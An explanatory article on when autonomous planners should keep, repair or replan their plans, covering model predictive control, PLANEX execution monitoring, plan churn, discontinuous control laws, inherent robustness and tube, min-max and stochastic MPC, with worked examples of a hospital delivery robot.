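# When autonomous planners should replan and when they should keep their current plan

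## Plans, disturbances and the choice to replan

An autonomous planner is a robot, a vehicle or a piece of software that works out its actions in advance and then carries them out. Meanwhile, the world keeps changing. Someone may shut a door, a wheel may slip, or a customer may cancel an order. After each change, the planner has to decide whether its current plan is still good enough to act on. Most research on that decision comes from control engineering, where a controller may revise a string of numerical commands many times a second, and from automated planning, a branch of AI in which a plan might be a dozen steps such as "go to the next room".

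Suppose a robot carries blood samples from a hospital ward on the third floor to the laboratory in the basement. Its plan is the sequence of actions it intends to carry out: leave the ward, follow the corridor, ride the east lift down and hand the samples over at the laboratory hatch. A plan may leave the order of some actions open. If the robot also has to message the laboratory before it arrives, it can do so at any point on the way.

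A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation the agent may be in. A policy for the same errand would already cover the broken lift, the crowded corridor and the flat battery. In principle this is strictly better than a plan, but once a problem has more than a few variables, there are too many situations to compute a good action for each. So most agents plan for the situation they are in and plan again when it changes.

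Every plan relies on a model of how actions change the world. A plan can go wrong because of a disturbance, which is an influence on the system that the model leaves out or cannot predict, such as a pedestrian or a slope in the floor. It can also go wrong because of model error, which is a mistake in the model itself, such as when a robot's wheels are two per cent smaller than the model specifies. The robot's sensors cannot distinguish the two, since in both cases the robot is somewhere other than predicted. But the wrong wheel size will cause the same error in the next plan, whereas a pedestrian walks away.

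In open-loop execution, the agent carries out a fixed sequence of actions regardless of what it measures along the way. In closed-loop execution, each new measurement can change the next action. Closed-loop execution would have no advantage if the model were exact and there were no disturbances.

### One cycle of model predictive control

Model predictive control (MPC) is the standard way to give a planner closed-loop behaviour. It optimises a plan over a finite stretch of future (the horizon), carries out the first part, then optimises again.

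Suppose the robot measures its position in the corridor and finds that it is 13 cm to the left of the centre line. At each step it can shift sideways by some amount u, and its model is simply that the next offset x equals the present offset plus u. Large offsets are bad because the robot clips door frames, and large shifts are bad because they shake the samples. With a horizon of three steps, the planner therefore looks for the shifts that minimise

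x₁² + x₂² + x₃² + u₀² + u₁² + u₂², where xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + uₖ and x₀ = 13.

The optimal plan is to move right by 8 cm, then 3 cm, then 1 cm, which should leave the robot 5, 2 and finally 1 cm off centre. The total cost is 104. For a general starting offset x, the lowest achievable cost is 8x²/13. The function that gives this lowest cost for each starting state is called the value function.

The robot carries out only the first shift. The floor slopes and pushes the robot 2 cm to the left at every step, a disturbance that the model leaves out, so the next measured offset is 7 cm instead of the predicted 5 cm. The robot discards the two remaining shifts, solves the same problem again from 7 cm, and moves right by about 4.3 cm. The slope pushes it again, so the offset is 4.7 cm. With further replanning, the offset falls to 3.8 cm at the next step and eventually settles at 3.25 cm.

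A robot that made one long plan at the start and followed it without revising it would pick up 2 cm of error at every step. After thirty steps it would be about 60 cm off, and in a hospital corridor it would probably be touching the wall. Replanning at every step holds the error to a few centimetres but does not remove it, because each new plan comes from the same model, which leaves out the slope.

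MPC amounts to a policy, even though nobody writes the policy down. In the corridor, the first shift is always 8/13 of the measured offset, towards the centre, so the measurement determines the action. The controller computes the action for each situation as it arises. The execution depth is the number of actions the controller carries out before planning again. It is one here, but a robot with a slower computer might use two or three.

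### Keep, repair, replan or abandon

Basic MPC replans constantly. This takes little computation when the robot only has to choose three sideways shifts. A plan for the whole errand takes longer to compute, and the laboratory staff may have arranged their morning around it. When events differ from the predictions of this longer plan, the robot has four options.

An autonomous planner can keep its current plan when a disturbance leaves the rest of the plan as good as before. For example, if a cleaner's trolley blocks a corridor for ten seconds, a robot can wait and then continue with the same plan.

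The robot can repair the plan, changing only what is needed to make it work again. The east lift is out of service and the west lift is twenty metres further on, so the robot takes the west lift instead, adds a short detour and keeps the rest of the plan, including the hatch and the arrival time.

The robot can replan, computing a new plan from the current situation without trying to preserve the old one. If a fire alarm has shut the doors to the whole wing, with the robot on the wrong side, hardly any of the old steps are worth saving. The robot then looks for any route to the basement from where it is, perhaps reordering its other deliveries.

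The robot can also abandon the goal. If the ward cancels the test, or the samples have grown too old to use, no route will help. The robot then drops the errand, or postpones it until conditions change, and takes up another.

The event alone does not determine the choice. If the lift will be back in two minutes, waiting may beat the detour, and if the samples expire in five, neither may be worth it. Talamadupula, Smith and Kambhampati (2014), in *The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning*, offer a tidy way to see what separates repair from a fresh start. The old plan solved a problem with initial state I and goal G. The world has moved, and the agent now faces a new state I′ and perhaps a new goal G′. It has to find a plan for the new problem subject to a set of constraints that it inherits from the old plan. If that set is empty, the agent is starting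 afresh. If the constraints penalise departures from the old steps, the result looks like repair. A third possibility is to penalise broken promises to other agents, whatever happens to the steps themselves. (The three authors use "replanning" for all of these, which is wider than the usual contrast with repair.)

### PLANEX and the first execution monitors

Execution monitoring, which means checking a plan while an agent carries it out, is about as old as robot planning. In the early 1970s, the Stanford Research Institute had a wheeled robot that pushed boxes between rooms. A program called STRIPS made the robot's plans, and another, PLANEX, supervised their execution. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) describes how PLANEX did this.

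For each point in the plan, PLANEX keeps a list of the facts that must be true for the remaining steps to run and reach the goal. Before each action, it checks these lists from the end of the plan backwards. If the final list holds, the task is done. Otherwise, the robot carries out the step that follows the first list found to hold. If none of the lists holds, PLANEX calls STRIPS to plan new steps, which is an early example of event-triggered replanning.

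This one check handles many situations. Fikes describes a task in which a robot must push three boxes together, starting from a faulty model of the rooms. On its way to the first box, the robot bumps into a box missing from the model. It backs off, takes a picture, adds the obstacle to the model and tries the same action again, since the conditions for that action still hold. It then finds that the first box is not where the model had it but already next to the second, so once the model is corrected, PLANEX skips the step of pushing them together. Later the robot finds a door shut that should be open. No list of conditions is true any more, so STRIPS produces a five-step detour through a third room. The detour gets the last box into the right room, and the robot finishes with the last push of its original plan.

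Fikes calls that detour "replanning", but by the definitions above it is closer to repair, because STRIPS searches for a way back to some point on the old plan and the robot resumes from there. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, say that a short sequence of this type is usually enough.

They also considered making a whole new plan after every step. This would remove many of the problems of execution, they wrote, but would obviously take too much computation. A PDP-10 mainframe controlled their robot by radio, and computing has become vastly cheaper since. If computation were the only drawback of replanning, the question of when to replan would now be mostly of historical interest.

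### The price of replanning too seldom and too often

An agent that replans too seldom acts on stale assumptions. The hospital robot drives to a lift that broke down ten minutes ago and discovers the fault only at the door. Such an agent also misses helpful changes, such as the box that is already in place. Uncorrected errors also grow, sometimes faster than their initial size suggests. The slope in the corridor added 2 cm of error at each step, and a one-degree heading error puts the robot 17 cm to the side after ten metres.

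Replanning too often wastes computation and causes delay. If a round of planning takes two seconds and the robot is moving at a metre a second, the new plan starts two metres behind the robot unless the planner accounts for this movement. The robot can avoid this problem by stopping while it plans, but it will then arrive later.

A robot can also fail by wavering between plans. Suppose that the east and west lifts are almost equally quick, and that the robot re-estimates the queues every second. When two people join the east queue, it turns west. When one of them gives up, it turns back. Each plan may be the best available when the robot makes it, but the robot still spends the morning going back and forth between the lifts. This can happen when plans are nearly tied. Frequently rewriting a plan for negligible gain is called plan churn. Faster computers don't cure it, and may well make it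 worse by letting the robot change its plan more often.

Replanning can also affect others, who build on an agent's plan once they know it. Talamadupula, Smith and colleagues, in *A Theory of Intra-Agent Replanning*, give the example of a traveller flying from Phoenix to Los Angeles with a long stopover in Las Vegas, where a friend has arranged to come to the airport. A cheaper fare appears, and on price alone the traveller should switch, but doing so may mean stranding the friend, forfeiting a non-refundable ticket and missing a deadline in Los Angeles. They also describe two planetary rovers, one of which relies on the other to send its results back to base.

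The traveller is committed to the meeting, not to the itinerary. A new itinerary could keep the route through Las Vegas but shorten the stop by two hours, so that the traveller misses the friend, while another could change every flight and keep the appointment. An agent that changes its plan as little as possible can therefore still break its promises, although in mild cases small changes to the plan also keep them.

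Changing a plan creates work for somebody even when it breaks no promise. Talamadupula and colleagues point out that the agent may have to tell others about the change and explain it to a human supervisor. It may also have to run new simulations, because the model behind the plan was incomplete and the earlier checks covered only the old plan. A cost function that measures only distance and time leaves out this work, so a planner using it will switch plans to save one second.

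### Three meanings of stability

People who write about these drawbacks often say they want "stable" behaviour, by which they can mean any of three things that do not imply one another.

In control engineering, stability is a property of the controlled system. The system is stable if it stays near its target after a small push, and asymptotically stable if it also eventually returns to the target. Neither definition depends on how much the plan changes. On a level floor, the corridor robot keeps only 5/13 of its offset at each step, so an offset of 13 cm shrinks to 5 cm, then 1.9 cm, then 0.7 cm.

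Plan stability is how little a new plan differs from the plan it replaces. Fox, Gerevini and colleagues introduced the term in *Plan stability* (2006) and argued that the property is valuable. One of their reasons, according to Talamadupula and colleagues, was the mental load on people who have to watch the agent at work. According to *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025), which covers planners that break large tasks into smaller ones, Fox and colleagues took the word "stability" from control theory by analogy. The analogy is loose. A robot that blindly follows its first plan down the sloping corridor ends up against the wall, yet it has perfect plan stability because its plan never changes.

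The remaining sense describes a policy whose output changes only a little when its input changes a little. The usual measure is the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of change in a function's output to change in its input. For the corridor rule it is 8/13, so if the measured offset changes by 1 cm, the correction changes by about 0.6 cm. A small constant does not guarantee good control, since a robot that never corrects its course has a constant of zero and never gets back to the centre line.

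Good control doesn't guarantee a small Lipschitz constant either. If there is a pillar in the middle of the corridor, the robot has two modes, or distinct good ways to act, because it can pass on the left or the right. The shortest way round is on whichever side of the centre line the robot is already on, even if it is only a millimetre off centre. The robot gets past the pillar and returns to the centre line either way, so a control engineer would be satisfied. But the best action jumps from one side to the other at the centre line, and no finite Lipschitz constant can bound that change.

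## Why a small change can flip the best plan

At the pillar, a small sideways move by the robot can switch the best path from one side to the other without a jump in its length. Suppose the robot is 4 m short of the pillar, its goal is on the centre line 4 m beyond it, and it has to pass half a metre to the left or right of the pillar's centre. If we ignore the pillar's thickness, both paths are 8.06 m long from the centre line. If the robot starts 1 cm to the left, the left path is about 1.2 mm shorter and the right path about 1.2 mm longer. If it starts 1 cm to the right, these figures swap. Moving the robot 2 cm, from the first starting point to the second, therefore shifts the best path by a metre at the pillar but leaves its length unchanged.

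This happens whenever two routes compete. Each has its own cost, L(x) or R(x), which changes gradually with the starting point x, and the value function takes the lower of the two:

V(x) = min{L(x), R(x)}.

The two curves have the same height where they cross, so V is continuous there, although its slope changes. But the best plan switches abruptly between left and right, because a route halfway between them goes through the pillar.

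Rawlings (2022), in *Nonlinear model predictive control*, illustrates the same effect with a smooth cost function that has two valleys. As x passes zero, one valley becomes lower than the other, so the best action jumps between them, while the best cost only has a kink. For the best cost to jump, the set of allowed actions has to change abruptly. In one of Rawlings's examples, an interval of allowed actions narrows to a single point as x rises to zero and then vanishes, leaving only a second interval some distance away. In the hospital, this would be a gap between two parked trolleys exactly as wide as the robot. If someone nudges a trolley and narrows the gap by a millimetre, the robot has to take another corridor, and the best cost rises by the full cost of the detour.

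### Two routes that nearly tie

When two routes take nearly the same time, errors in the estimated travel times can flip the plan even if nothing in the building has changed. Suppose the left route to the basement takes 10.00 minutes and the right route takes 10.02. Each time the robot replans, it estimates both times, with independent errors spread uniformly between −0.03 and +0.03 minutes.

The right route looks better when the error on the left exceeds the error on the right by more than 0.02. The difference between two such errors has a triangular distribution from −0.06 to +0.06, so the probability is

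(0.06 − 0.02)² / (2 × 0.06²) = 2/9, or about 22%.

Two consecutive replans choose different routes, either left then right or right then left, with probability 2 × 2/9 × 7/9 = 28/81, or about 35%. If the true gap were 0.04, the probability would be about 10%, and with a gap of 0.06 or more it would be zero.

A single flip wastes almost no time. The right-hand route is 0.02 minutes slower, and the robot picks it 22% of the time, so one noisy choice loses about a quarter of a second on average. The loss from this kind of mistake is always small because noise can reverse the order of two plans only if their travel times differ by less than the noise.

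That reassurance holds for a robot that chooses once. If the robot instead replans a hundred times along a corridor that both routes share, it will change its route about 34 times. If each change takes six seconds, because the robot has to slow down, cancel one lift and call the other, the changes add up to 3.4 minutes, a third of the journey, to save at most 1.2 seconds. The planner leaves this time out because it evaluates every plan as if the robot were going to follow it to the end.

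In many layouts the wavering stops by itself. If the two lifts are in opposite directions, each metre towards the left one makes the left route shorter and the right route longer, and the difference soon becomes larger than the noise. Wavering does more harm when progress doesn't separate the options, for example because the routes share an approach or because queues keep restoring the tie. It also does more harm when the robot replans very often, since the robot hardly moves between one estimate and the next. Real sensor errors usually persist for a while, though, so replanning ten times as often would probably not produce ten times as many flips. The usual remedy is a switching margin, the amount by which a new plan must beat the current one before the robot adopts it.

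### Why some dividing line must exist

When an obstacle is in the way, no rule can change smoothly from going left to going right without a dividing line. *Stability and stabilization* illustrates this with a dog, a stationary cat, and a rectangular obstacle. The dog picks its direction from its current position alone, and at some position it has to make a discontinuous decision between going left and going right.

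To see why, suppose a ring of robots stands around the pillar, with a rubber band running through their hands. They all follow the same rule to the same goal. If the rule is continuous (and smooth enough that each starting point leads to a single path), robots that start close together stay close together for any fixed length of time, so the band can stretch and bend but not break. If every robot reaches the goal, the band eventually shrinks to a small loop there. But the band started around the pillar, which reaches the ceiling, so it can't come off without breaking or passing through the pillar. Therefore, either the rule is not continuous or some robots never reach the goal.

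Milnor proved the general version. If a smooth rule brings an agent stably to a goal, the set of starting points from which it succeeds must be a smoothly deformed copy of ordinary, unbroken space. A floor with a pillar in it has a hole, so no smooth rule can bring the agent stably to a goal from every point on that floor. This is true however the rule is computed, so it applies to a neural-network policy as much as to an optimiser.

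Whether a smooth rule can bring a system to its target from every starting point depends on the shape of the free space, and adding an obstacle can sometimes make such a rule possible. For a telescope that can point in any direction, the possible directions form a sphere, and no smooth rule can bring it to a chosen target from all of them. If there is one patch of sky where it must never point, such a rule does exist, because a sphere with one patch removed can be flattened into a plane. *Constrained Stabilization on the n-Sphere* (2019) explains that with two forbidden patches, no such rule exists.

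According to *Constrained Stabilization*, a continuous rule can still reach the goal from almost every starting point, failing only on a thin set of exceptions. Hybrid feedback reaches the goal from every starting point. A hybrid controller keeps a discrete memory, such as "passing on the left", alongside its measurements, so its action no longer depends on position alone. *Noise-Induced Navigation in Non-convex Domains and Compact Manifolds* (2026) instead adds random motion to move the agent off the points where a smooth rule would leave it stuck.

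A discontinuous rule without memory may work when there is no noise, but Sanfelice, Messina and colleagues prove in *Robust hybrid controllers for continuous-time systems with applications to obstacle avoidance* that arbitrarily small measurement errors can keep such a controller away from its target for good. If the robot is just to the left of the dividing line but its sensor reads just to the right, it steers right and crosses the line. The error then changes sign, and the robot steers left again. This is a worst case, because the errors have to be unlucky every time. The size of error needed depends on how often the robot measures. A robot that moves sideways at 50 cm a second and measures once a second is about 50 cm past the line by its next measurement, so a 1 cm error can't put the reading on the wrong side. If it measures a hundred times a second, it is only about 5 mm past the line,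 and the same error can. This is why the margin for noise vanishes as the sampling period shrinks, as Tuna, Sanfelice and colleagues found in *Hybrid MPC*.

### A stable controller that any push can undo

MPC may not cope with small disturbances even when there is no obstacle nearby, although each new plan starts from the agent's actual state. *Examples when nonlinear model predictive control is nonrobust* (Grimm, Tuna and colleagues, 2004) presents MPC controllers that are stable without disturbances but lose stability under arbitrarily small ones. Their earlier conference paper, *Examples of zero robustness in constrained model predictive control* (2003), identifies two causes: limits on the states the system may pass through, and short horizons combined with a strict condition on where the plan must end.

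An example of Teel's, one of the four, shows the second source at work. The state is a pair of numbers (x₁, x₂), and |x| is its distance from the goal at (0, 0). The controller picks a number u between −1 and 1, and the next state is

x₁⁺ = x₁(1 − u), x₂⁺ = |x|u.

The horizon is two steps, and the plan must end exactly at the goal. If x₁ is not zero, the only plan that does this is u = 1 followed by u = 0. The first action sets x₁ to zero and x₂ to the starting distance from the goal, and the second sets x₂ to zero. If x₁ is already zero, the best plan is to apply u = 0 immediately. Without disturbances, the controller therefore moves from (1, 1) to (0, 1.414), replans, and reaches the goal on the next step. It takes at most two steps from any starting point.

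Now let a disturbance add 0.001 to both numbers after every step. The first step ends at (0.001, 1.415). Since x₁ isn't zero, the only valid plan is again u = 1, then u = 0. The controller carries out the first action, the disturbance keeps x₁ from reaching zero, and the new plan again puts the useful action, u = 0, second.

| Step | No disturbance | Disturbed, replanning every step | Disturbed, replanning every second step |
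|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 1 | (0, 1.414) | (0.001, 1.415) | (0.001, 1.415) |
| 2 | (0, 0) | (0.001, 1.416) | (0.002, 0.001) |
| 3 | (0, 0) | (0.001, 1.417) | (0.001, 0.003) |
| 1,000 | (0, 0) | (0.001, 2.41) | (0.002, 0.001) |

The distance keeps growing forever, and a smaller disturbance only slows the growth. Each replan in the third column is optimal for the state it starts from, but the controller never reaches the goal. The last column, which follows from the same equations, shows that the controller stays within a few thousandths of the goal if it finishes each two-step plan before making another.

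The example is contrived, and it doesn't show that ordinary MPC is in constant danger of this. But the example's equations are continuous, and only the planner's answer jumps.

### When a planner can safely ignore disturbances

Some designs allow for disturbances explicitly, for instance by keeping the real trajectory inside a tube around the planned one. Most industrial MPC simply ignores them. Control engineers call such a controller inherently robust if it tolerates small disturbances anyway. In symbols, the distance from the goal after k steps must satisfy

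|x(k)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, k) + σ(w),

where w is the size of the largest disturbance so far. The term β depends on the starting distance and fades to zero with time. The term σ shrinks to zero as the disturbances do. Small pushes may therefore keep the agent slightly off its goal, as the sloping floor did to the corridor robot, but they can't drive it away.

Grimm and colleagues gave two sufficient conditions, which Allan, Bates and colleagues (2016) restate in *On the inherent robustness of optimal and suboptimal MPC*. If the system's equations are continuous, it is enough for either the control law or the value function to be continuous. Kuntz and Rawlings (2024), in *Beyond inherent robustness*, trace the control-law condition to work from the 1990s and credit Grimm and colleagues with the value-function condition. The planner must also still be able to find a valid plan after each disturbance,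 as Pannocchia, Rawlings and Wright (2011) explain in *Conditions under which suboptimal nonlinear MPC is inherently robust*.

The value function helps because, in a well-designed controller, it decreases at every step. A function that does this until the system reaches its goal is called a Lyapunov function, and it is the standard tool for proving stability. If the value function is continuous, a small disturbance raises it only a little, so the agent still makes progress until it is so close to the goal that its steps are tiny. In Teel's example, a small disturbance can raise it a lot. If the penalty for each step is the squared distance plus u², the first move from (1, 1) should reduce the value function from 5 to 2, but a disturbance of 0.001 raises it back to just over 5.

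A continuous control law protects the agent more directly, because an agent that is slightly out of place takes a slightly different action and ends up close to where it would have been.

Linear MPC with a quadratic cost meets both conditions. "Linear" means that the predicted states are weighted sums of the starting state and the actions, and "quadratic" means that the cost adds up squares, as in the corridor. If the limits on the robot's movement are flat-sided, as they usually are, the average of any two plans that satisfy them also satisfies them. Because squares penalise extremes, the average of two different plans also costs less than the average of their costs. Two different plans therefore can't tie for best, since their average would beat both. Because there is only one best plan, and the limits shift gradually with the starting state, the best plan changes gradually too. Averaging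 fails at the pillar because the average of a route to the left and a route to the right runs into it.

Limiting the size of the action changes the slope of the control law but leaves it continuous. Kuntz and Rawlings analyse the corridor model with a horizon of two steps and shifts of at most one unit. The best shift is 3/5 of the offset until the offset reaches 5/3, and one unit beyond that. They also use this controller to study model error by letting the real shift be 1 + θ times the planned one. The offset still converges to zero for any constant θ between −1 and 7/3, so a robot whose wheels are two per cent too small still converges to the centre line.

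These arguments assume that the planner finds the true optimum, but for nonlinear problems it often can't do so in the time available. Pannocchia and colleagues point out that a solver that stops early can produce a discontinuous control law even for a linear system. They nevertheless proved that such a controller can be as robust as an optimal one. The main requirement is that each search starts from the remainder of the previous plan, adjusted if necessary, and returns a plan that is no worse by the planner's objective. The action then depends on the previous plan as well as the measured state. They also require that the plan be allowed to end anywhere in a region around the goal, which rules out Teel's case, where it must end exactly at the goal.

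### A discontinuity that does no harm

A continuous value function is sufficient for robustness but not necessary. Messina, Tuna and Teel state in *Robust stabilization of discrete-time nonlinear systems by certainty equivalence output feedback* that, under mild assumptions, a system is robust if and only if it has some continuous Lyapunov function, which need not be the planner's own value function. Allan, Bates and colleagues produced what they believed was the first published example of a robust MPC controller with a discontinuous value function, though the discontinuity there lies a fixed distance away from the region where the controller keeps the system.

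Allan and Rawlings (2018), in *Inherent robustness of discontinuous MPC*, settled a harder case, in which the discontinuity runs right up to the goal. The system is

x₁⁺ = x₁ + u, x₂⁺ = x₂ + u³.

No continuous rule can bring this system to (0, 0), even though there is no obstacle. As Rawlings explains, u and u³ always have the same sign, so u must be negative when both coordinates are positive, and positive when both are negative. To change sign continuously, u would have to pass through zero somewhere, and at u = 0 the system stands still. *Stability and stabilization* calls such barriers "virtual obstacles" because they come from the equations.

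Allan and Rawlings use a three-step horizon, where a step u adds u to x₁ and u³ to x₂. The plan must end exactly at the origin, and each step's cost is the squared distance from the origin plus u². They show that the value function jumps along the curve x₂ = x₁³/9, where three equal steps of −x₁/3 reach the origin. From (1, 0.111), three steps of −1/3 do this at a total cost of about 1.9.

If the system starts slightly below the curve, no plan close to this one works. When three negative steps add up to −1, their cubes add up to at least 1/9 in size, and only equal steps achieve this minimum. A smaller sum of cubes requires a large step in the wrong direction. The best plan becomes roughly −1.34, then +1.67, then −1.33, and by direct calculation the cost rises from 1.9 to about 20.

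The controller is robust, even though this looks worse than Teel's example, because of where it sends the system. After the first step of any three-step plan, the system must be in a state from which two steps are enough. For positive x₁, those states satisfy x₂ ≥ x₁³/4, which puts them well above the curve where the value function jumps. For example, the first step from (1, 0.111) leads to (0.667, 0.074), while the curve at x₁ = 0.667 is at x₂ = 0.033. A disturbance would have to move the system that far to push it back across the curve. The distance shrinks near the goal, but so does the jump, and a crossing there does little damage.

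In Teel's example, the value function jumps on the line x₁ = 0, and the first step of every plan moves the system onto that line. Any disturbance, however small, then puts it on the worse side. Engineers therefore learn much more by checking whether the planned trajectory runs along a discontinuity or away from it than by finding that one exists.

### Real boundaries and noise

Many flips are correct. If the left lift breaks down and the left route now takes 14 minutes, the robot should switch to the right route, and every later replan will choose the same route. The jump at the gap between the trolleys is also correct, because a planner that smoothed it out would drive into one of them.

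A flip caused by noise tends to reverse when the robot measures again, even though nothing has changed in between. If the estimates for two routes are each off by at most 0.03, a measured advantage of more than 0.06 must be real. One comparison can't show whether a smaller advantage is real. Averaging nine estimates of each route would reduce the chance of preferring the slower one from 22% to under 1%, if the errors are independent. But averaging also means that a real but modest change takes several rounds to show up in full.

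If someone bumps the robot from 1 cm left of the centre line to 1 cm right of it, passing the pillar on the right really does become the better plan, with no noise involved. But staying with the left adds only 2.5 mm over eight metres, which is less than the robot would lose by turning its wheels. At the trolleys, keeping the old plan would make the whole errand fail. The two cases differ in how well the old plan scores from the robot's new position, and a planner usually discards that score once it has found the new best plan.

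## Robust model predictive control

Basic MPC responds to a disturbance by replanning, whereas robust MPC builds slack into the plan beforehand so that the agent can absorb the disturbance and keep its current plan.

Ordinary MPC often tolerates small disturbances too, but it can fail at hard limits. Suppose the corridor robot must stay within 1 m of the centre line, and its optimal plan runs exactly along that limit. A 5 cm push outward then leaves no valid plan, because the robot is already past the limit. Kuntz and Rawlings exclude such limits from their analysis because a planner that ignores disturbances is not guaranteed to always find a valid plan within them.

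The robot should evidently keep some distance from the limit. Tube MPC is a way to work out how much.

### A tube around one plan

Let x be the robot's offset in metres, u the sideways shift it makes, and w the push it gets from the floor or from people brushing past:

x⁺ = x + u + w, with |x| ≤ 1, |u| ≤ 1 and |w| ≤ 0.1.

The designers have to supply the bound of 0.1.

The planner starts with a nominal plan, which is the plan it would make if w were always zero. This plan has its own offsets z and shifts v, with z⁺ = z + v. While carrying it out, the robot compares its real offset with the planned one and corrects half the difference at each step:

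u = v − 0.5(x − z).

The next step is to bound the error, e = x − z. Subtracting the nominal equation from the real one gives

e⁺ = 0.5e + w.

The error does not depend on the plan, so one bound covers every plan the robot might make. If the error starts at zero, it is at most 0.1 m after one step, 0.15 m after two and 0.175 m after three. It never exceeds 0.2 m, because from there the correction halves it to 0.1 m and the worst push brings it back to 0.2 m. The tube therefore extends 0.2 m to either side of the planned trajectory.

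Finally, the designers tighten the limits by the size of the tube. The robot may be 0.2 m further out than planned, so planned offsets must stay within 0.8 m. The correction may need half that distance, 0.1 m, so planned shifts must stay within 0.9 m. If the nominal plan stays within these tighter limits, the real robot stays within the original ones, as long as the pushes don't exceed their bound.

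The table follows a robot that starts 0.8 m left of the centre line and plans to shift right by 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 m, then stay on the line. At every step, a disturbance pushes it 0.1 m to the left, which is the worst possible case.

| Step | Planned offset | Real offset with feedback | Error | Real offset without feedback | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
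| 2 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With feedback, the robot never has to change its plan, even though its actual shifts differ from the planned ones by up to 10 cm. Without feedback, the error can grow by 10 cm at every step and exceed the tube at the third step. After ten steps it can be as large as the limit, so a planner that allowed for these errors would have to reject every plan longer than ten steps.

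A controller that replans at every step will overestimate how far the robot can drift if its predictions leave out the corrections it will make later. In *Robust Model Predictive Control*, Raković (2016) compares this kind of planning to "a careless man crossing street".

### Replanning inside the tube

Raković developed this form of tube MPC with Mayne between 2002 and 2006. In their 2005 paper with Seron, *Robust model predictive control of constrained linear systems with bounded disturbances*, the planner can also choose where the nominal plan starts. The plan can start away from the robot's real position, as long as that position is inside the tube.

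This freedom makes the plan less sensitive to small pushes. A robot at 0.5 m can plan from any offset between 0.3 and 0.7 m, and it picks 0.3, which minimises the objective. When it is within 0.2 m of the centre line, it plans from zero, and the best plan is to stay there. A push that moves the robot a few centimetres within that band changes the correction but not the plan. Mayne, Seron and Raković treat the band as the goal for a system with disturbances and prove that the system converges to it exponentially fast. The optimisation is about as hard as in ordinary MPC, because the designers compute the tube before the robot sets off.

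Raković and Mayne (2005), in *A Simple Tube Controller for Efficient Robust Model Predictive Control*, show why the guarantee still holds at the next step. After any permitted disturbance, the real state is still inside the tube around the next planned state, so the rest of the old plan remains valid. The value function must therefore fall at every step by at least the cost of the nominal step just taken, whereas in Teel's example a disturbance of 0.001 was enough to raise it. A robot with a valid tube also doesn't have to replan to stay within its limits, so it can replan when a better plan would be worth having.

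The correction uses some of the robot's capacity to act. Raković and Mayne test a double integrator, a standard model of position and speed, with disturbances of up to 0.5 and an input limit of 2.4. The feedback rule they report can use about 0.88 of that 2.4, which leaves 1.52 for the planner. They choose the rule by optimisation to use as little of the limits as possible. In the corridor, correcting the whole error at once would halve the tube to 0.1 and still need only 0.1 of the shift limit, but the robot would also react in full to every error in its position sensor.

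Another version starts each nominal plan from the measured position. The error starts at zero, so the limits can tighten gradually. Planned offsets may reach 0.9 after one step, 0.85 after two and 0.825 after three. *Region of Attraction Estimation for Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2026) applies this constraint tightening to a two-wheeled inverted pendulum, which has to balance like a Segway.

### Planning for the worst case or for the odds

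Tube MPC keeps the robot within its limits even in the worst case, but it picks the plan that would be best without disturbances. Min-max MPC instead picks the plan with the best worst case. Suppose the east lift takes 10 minutes to get the robot to the basement, or 15 if theatre staff are using it, while a ramp always takes 12. Min-max planning chooses the ramp, which is two minutes slower than the lift when the lift is free. The lift is faster on average if staff use it less than 40% of the time.

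Like tube MPC, min-max MPC needs a bound on the disturbances but no probabilities. In its exact form it optimises over policies, because a robot pushed left should later act differently from one pushed right. Even if every push is either −0.1 or +0.1, there are 16 sequences over four steps and more than a million over twenty. In *Feedback min-max model predictive control*, Kerrigan and Maciejowski describe the general problem as too demanding for practical use, and Raković calls the exact approach "clearly intractable". Tube MPC avoids this difficulty by fixing the form of the policy in advance, as a planned action plus a simple correction.

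Stochastic MPC instead caps the probability that the robot breaks a limit. Suppose the pushes in the corridor are independent and equally likely to take any value between −0.1 and 0.1. With the same feedback, the long-run probability that the error exceeds 0.15 on a given side is 1/288, or about 0.35%. Designers who accept that risk at each step can let the planned offset reach 0.85 instead of 0.8. If they allow 0.9, the risk is 5/72, or about 7%. The limit on the shift normally stays hard, because a motor can't exceed its maximum power.

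Simulations can set the margins beforehand, so the online computation can be as light as in tube MPC. By a standard formula, about 1,100 simulated disturbance sequences are enough to find, with 99% confidence, a single margin that the error will exceed at most 1% of the time.

However, these odds hold only if the pushes are independent. If the floor slopes and every push is 0.1 to the left, the pushes stay within their bound but are not independent, and a robot that plans to stay at 0.85 will be over the limit from the third step onwards. Even when the pushes are independent, the small risk at each step adds up. A robot that follows the 0.85 line for 288 steps will cross the limit once on average.

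*Collective Tube Model Predictive Control With Distribution-Free Joint Safety Certificates* (2026) limits the risk for the whole trajectory. The simplest way is to divide the permitted risk among all the steps and variables. With a total of 5%, ten steps and two variables, each variable gets 0.25% at each step. This is too cautious when errors tend to occur together, since it counts the same bad trajectory several times. The collective method instead uses data to scale the whole tube at once, without assuming a particular distribution. Its benchmark is a double integrator with disturbances that are neither Gaussian nor independent over time.

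### Where the bound comes from

A tube is guaranteed to contain the error only if the disturbances stay within the assumed bound. If the pushes in the corridor are really up to 0.15 m, the error can leave the tube at the second step and eventually reach 0.3 m, so a robot that plans to stay at 0.8 m may end up 1.1 m out. The robot could not detect this from the plan alone, but it could notice when it has left the tube and replan then.

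A bound that is too large is also a problem because it can rule out safe routes. Suppose a doorway leaves the robot 0.15 m of room on either side. A tube of 0.2 m doesn't fit, so the planner rejects the doorway and takes a detour. If the pushes there never exceed 0.02 m, a tube of 0.04 m would be enough and the detour is unnecessary.

Even with the right disturbance bound, a crude calculation can make the tube wider than necessary. *Explicit Bounds on the Hausdorff Distance for Truncated mRPI Sets* (2025) gives an example with two state variables, limits of ±2 and disturbances of up to 0.05 in each. A simple formula gives a tube of radius 0.65, almost a third of the way to the limit. The paper's more careful method gives a much smaller tube that still contains the real trajectory. Direct calculation from the same equations shows that the errors can't exceed about 0.11 in one variable and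 0.43 in the other.

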